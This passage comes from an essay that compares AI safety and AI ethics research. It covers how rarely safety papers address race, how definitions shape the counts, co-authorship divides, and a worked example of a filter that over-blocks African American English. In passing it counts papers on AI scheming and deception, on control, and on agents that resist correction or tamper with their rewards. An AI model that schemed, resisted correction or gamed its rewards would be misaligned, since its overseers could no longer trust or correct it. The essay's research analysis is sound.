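|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Models' internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

This matches the prediction about evidence, although most ethics papers also rely on automated measurements. The researchers surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI* attributed the shortage of human studies mainly to a lack of time, money and access to participants. Those with a technical background also tended to value such studies less and worked with other disciplines less often.

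Safety researchers have their own reasons to worry about this shortage. *Studying People to Study AI* cites the example of explainable AI, a field that built tools on the assumption that people make better decisions when they are given explanations of a model's output. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on the model too much. A safeguard that does well on automated tests could fail for similar reasons when people use it.

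Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one describes an interpretability method that can be used to analyse bias in image generators, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss control of AGI. No safety abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers (1.8 per cent) do, but at that rate about 40 safety papers would have named them, so the absence is unlikely to be chance.

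Silva and Oduro found 254 papers in which race was a substantial or central subject. Such papers made up about 8 per cent of papers at the ethics conferences, 0.6 per cent at the language conferences and 0.06 per cent at the machine learning conferences. Silva and Oduro conclude that research on racial harm did not rise along with safety research at the mainstream conferences. But they give figures by conference only for all six years combined, so the figures do not show whether the number at those conferences rose. Overall, race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 to 69, roughly in proportion to ethics research.

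Only three of the 254 papers had abstracts that described racial harm in safety terms. One of them, the study of Black motorists and community-based road safety, appeared at an ethics conference. The most telling of the other papers are about safety measures. Researchers found that methods for removing toxic language, detecting hate speech and training models to behave well can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. They published these findings as ethics, although a safety measure that harms the people it should protect is a safety failure under the broad definition and arguably under the narrow one.

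### What the definitions decide

Silva and Oduro used the narrow sense of AI safety because company frameworks use it. This choice greatly affects which papers count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified papers from many of the same conferences with a broader definition that includes robustness and explanation. Silva and Oduro's model classified as safety only 27.3 per cent of the 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, but it classified 81.1 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics. Researchers evidently agree much more on what AI ethics is than on what AI safety is.

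Under the instructions, papers on social bias in language models also counted as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. This makes the finding that race research belongs to ethics "partly true by construction", as Silva and Oduro admit. They say they rely instead on three measures that do not depend on these labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary researchers use for racial harm, and where their papers appear.

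However, the number of safety papers that mention race depends on the labels, because a paper on racial bias no longer counts as a safety paper once the rule has moved it to ethics. The vocabulary is better evidence, because the model recorded it separately for every race-focused paper, whatever its class. But Silva and Oduro looked for race only in papers already classed as safety or ethics, so they would have missed a study of unequal error rates that the model had classed as reliability.

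Abstracts also leave things out, so this count would miss, for example, results by race that a safety paper reports only in an appendix. Silva and Oduro present their figures as a record of what researchers choose to highlight, and plan to check the full text of some papers.

The count cannot establish that Wynter's theory explains the pattern. Someone who had never read her could have made the same predictions from the fields' different conferences and training. Silva and Oduro write that harms are classed as catastrophe or bias according to who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is, but they did not measure severity or report how often safety abstracts name women, disabled people or workers. If safety papers rarely name any group, they may omit Black people because of a general habit of writing about models instead of people. Wynter's supporters could answer that this habit is the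 problem, since people tend to imagine a human being with no stated identity as white and Western. That is a serious argument, but it needs evidence about how researchers picture the people they mean to protect.

### Catastrophe is rare too

Of the 28 papers on the most alarming subjects, 14 are about scheming and deception, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to) and one about biological risk. These conference papers do not support the claim that existential risk has taken over AI research. The claim may still hold for company frameworks, government institutes or grants.

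The 1.3 per cent figure underestimates the share of researchers who worry about catastrophe, because each paper was counted only under its main topic, which does not show why the work was done. Interpretability researchers, for example, may hope to detect a scheming model or may simply be curious about neural networks. Scalable oversight and the mathematical theory of agents also grew partly out of concern about superhuman AI. Adding papers on those two topics, on monitoring, and on test models deliberately made to misbehave brings the total to 199, which is still only 9.1 per cent of safety papers, even on this generous count.

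Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much catastrophe-focused research appears. They also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. Their count stops in 2025, so it misses any research prompted by the break-ins of July 2026.

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), used nearly the opposite definition and also found that existential risk made up little of the literature. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for work on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed up references from influential papers, and kept 383 papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motive.

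Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a model fail. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers about extinction and others on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. They concluded that AI safety continues the work of older safety fields such as aviation, where engineers also test for failures and design systems to withstand them.

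They warn that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose useful safety measures. The last danger should matter to researchers focused on catastrophe, who may need those people's support to pass a law.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search for "robust" was bound to bring in a lot of ordinary engineering, which Silva and Oduro's narrow definition was bound to leave out. Both searches found little on existential risk, and together they are better evidence than either alone. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums and most preprints, so neither study shows how much of all safety research concerns extinction.

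The variety in the counted papers also differs from the variety community-centred critics want. Researchers can study noisy data, adversarial attacks and safe robots without asking who suffers when AI systems fail.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the people who write the papers. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keywords and then a language model. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list, and mixed if they came from both lists. They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

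They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within one field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety authors alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. The total is higher than either part because a collaboration between the fields is counted in both separate percentages but only once in the total. The separate percentages imply about 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every one between the fields. The total is then (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1 per cent.

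That sum leaves no room for collaborations with mixed authors, who made up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller apparently left them out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. The remaining authors are still divided, since only about half of their collaborations would fall within one field if they chose partners without regard to field. But "83.1 per cent of collaborations" makes the whole research community sound more divided than it is, because half of its regular authors have used the vocabulary of both fields.

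Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect researchers in general, as in many research networks.

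Their evidence on distance is similarly modest. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent when labels were random. But they connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were less often connected to one another than to safety researchers. Co-authorship also doesn't measure who reads whom, and safety researchers could learn a good deal from ethics papers without writing any with ethics researchers.

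### Joining the fields through shared problems

Roytburg and Miller want conferences to hold joint sessions with reviewers from both safety and ethics, and researchers to build tests that measure fairness and resistance to attack together. They also suggest that the two fields exchange methods. For example, ethics researchers could use interpretability in audits, and safety researchers could use participatory design to find out which human values a system should follow.

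In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) propose that researchers in the two communities identify problems both already study and work on those together, while stating openly where they disagree. They call this "critical bridging". They do not ask the communities to merge or to agree on moral philosophy, and they accept that separate lines of research can be valuable.

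To look for such problems, they compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. The safety set combined their earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, so it includes some work that Silva and Oduro left out. Researchers in both fields studied how to explain a model's decisions, how to make benchmarks reliable, what happens when data changes after training, and how people misuse AI, but often for different purposes. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that people could use to hold a system to account after it failed, while safety researchers wanted to prevent the failure. Safety papers almost never used participatory methods.

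Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. The scores put 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category called disengagement and only 59 papers in critical bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but a paper got the lowest engagement score if it never mentioned the other field. A paper on the mathematics of neural networks could get that score just because racial justice was outside its topic. The result shows that bridging is rare, but doesn't show that most researchers are avoiding the other field.

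The language of safety papers has been moving closer to that of ethics papers, which may mean the two fields' interests are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the spread of AI writing tools may explain part of the trend.

The filters that wrongly block African American English would suit their proposal. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 harmless messages, 100 of them in that dialect, and blocks 11 of the 100 and nine of the other 900. A safety team that reports only the overall false-alarm rate will find 2 per cent, while an ethics team that separates the groups will find 11 per cent for messages in the dialect and 1 per cent for the rest. A joint test could report the overall and group rates, along with the share of real abuse the filter catches. The safety team would learn where its filter fails, and the ethics team would learn whether a fairer setting lets more abuse through.

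People can work on such a project without changing their minds about extinction, which is the great advantage of starting from problems. This approach works less well when the two sides want incompatible things. If a community wants the police to stop using face recognition, a more accurate and secure version is not a compromise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation may be better where cooperation would weaken regulation or shield a company from criticism. Their study doesn't cover funding or political influence, which may do more than misunderstanding to keep the fields apart.

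Silva and Oduro also warn that readers may take their count as a reason to absorb race research into safety on safety's existing terms. With the filter, this would happen if a company added a score for African American English but let only its safety team decide how many wrongly blocked messages were acceptable. The dialect's speakers would then be studied without having a say in the research. A joint project could ask them to help set that limit before the test, when nobody knows which version of the filter would pass.
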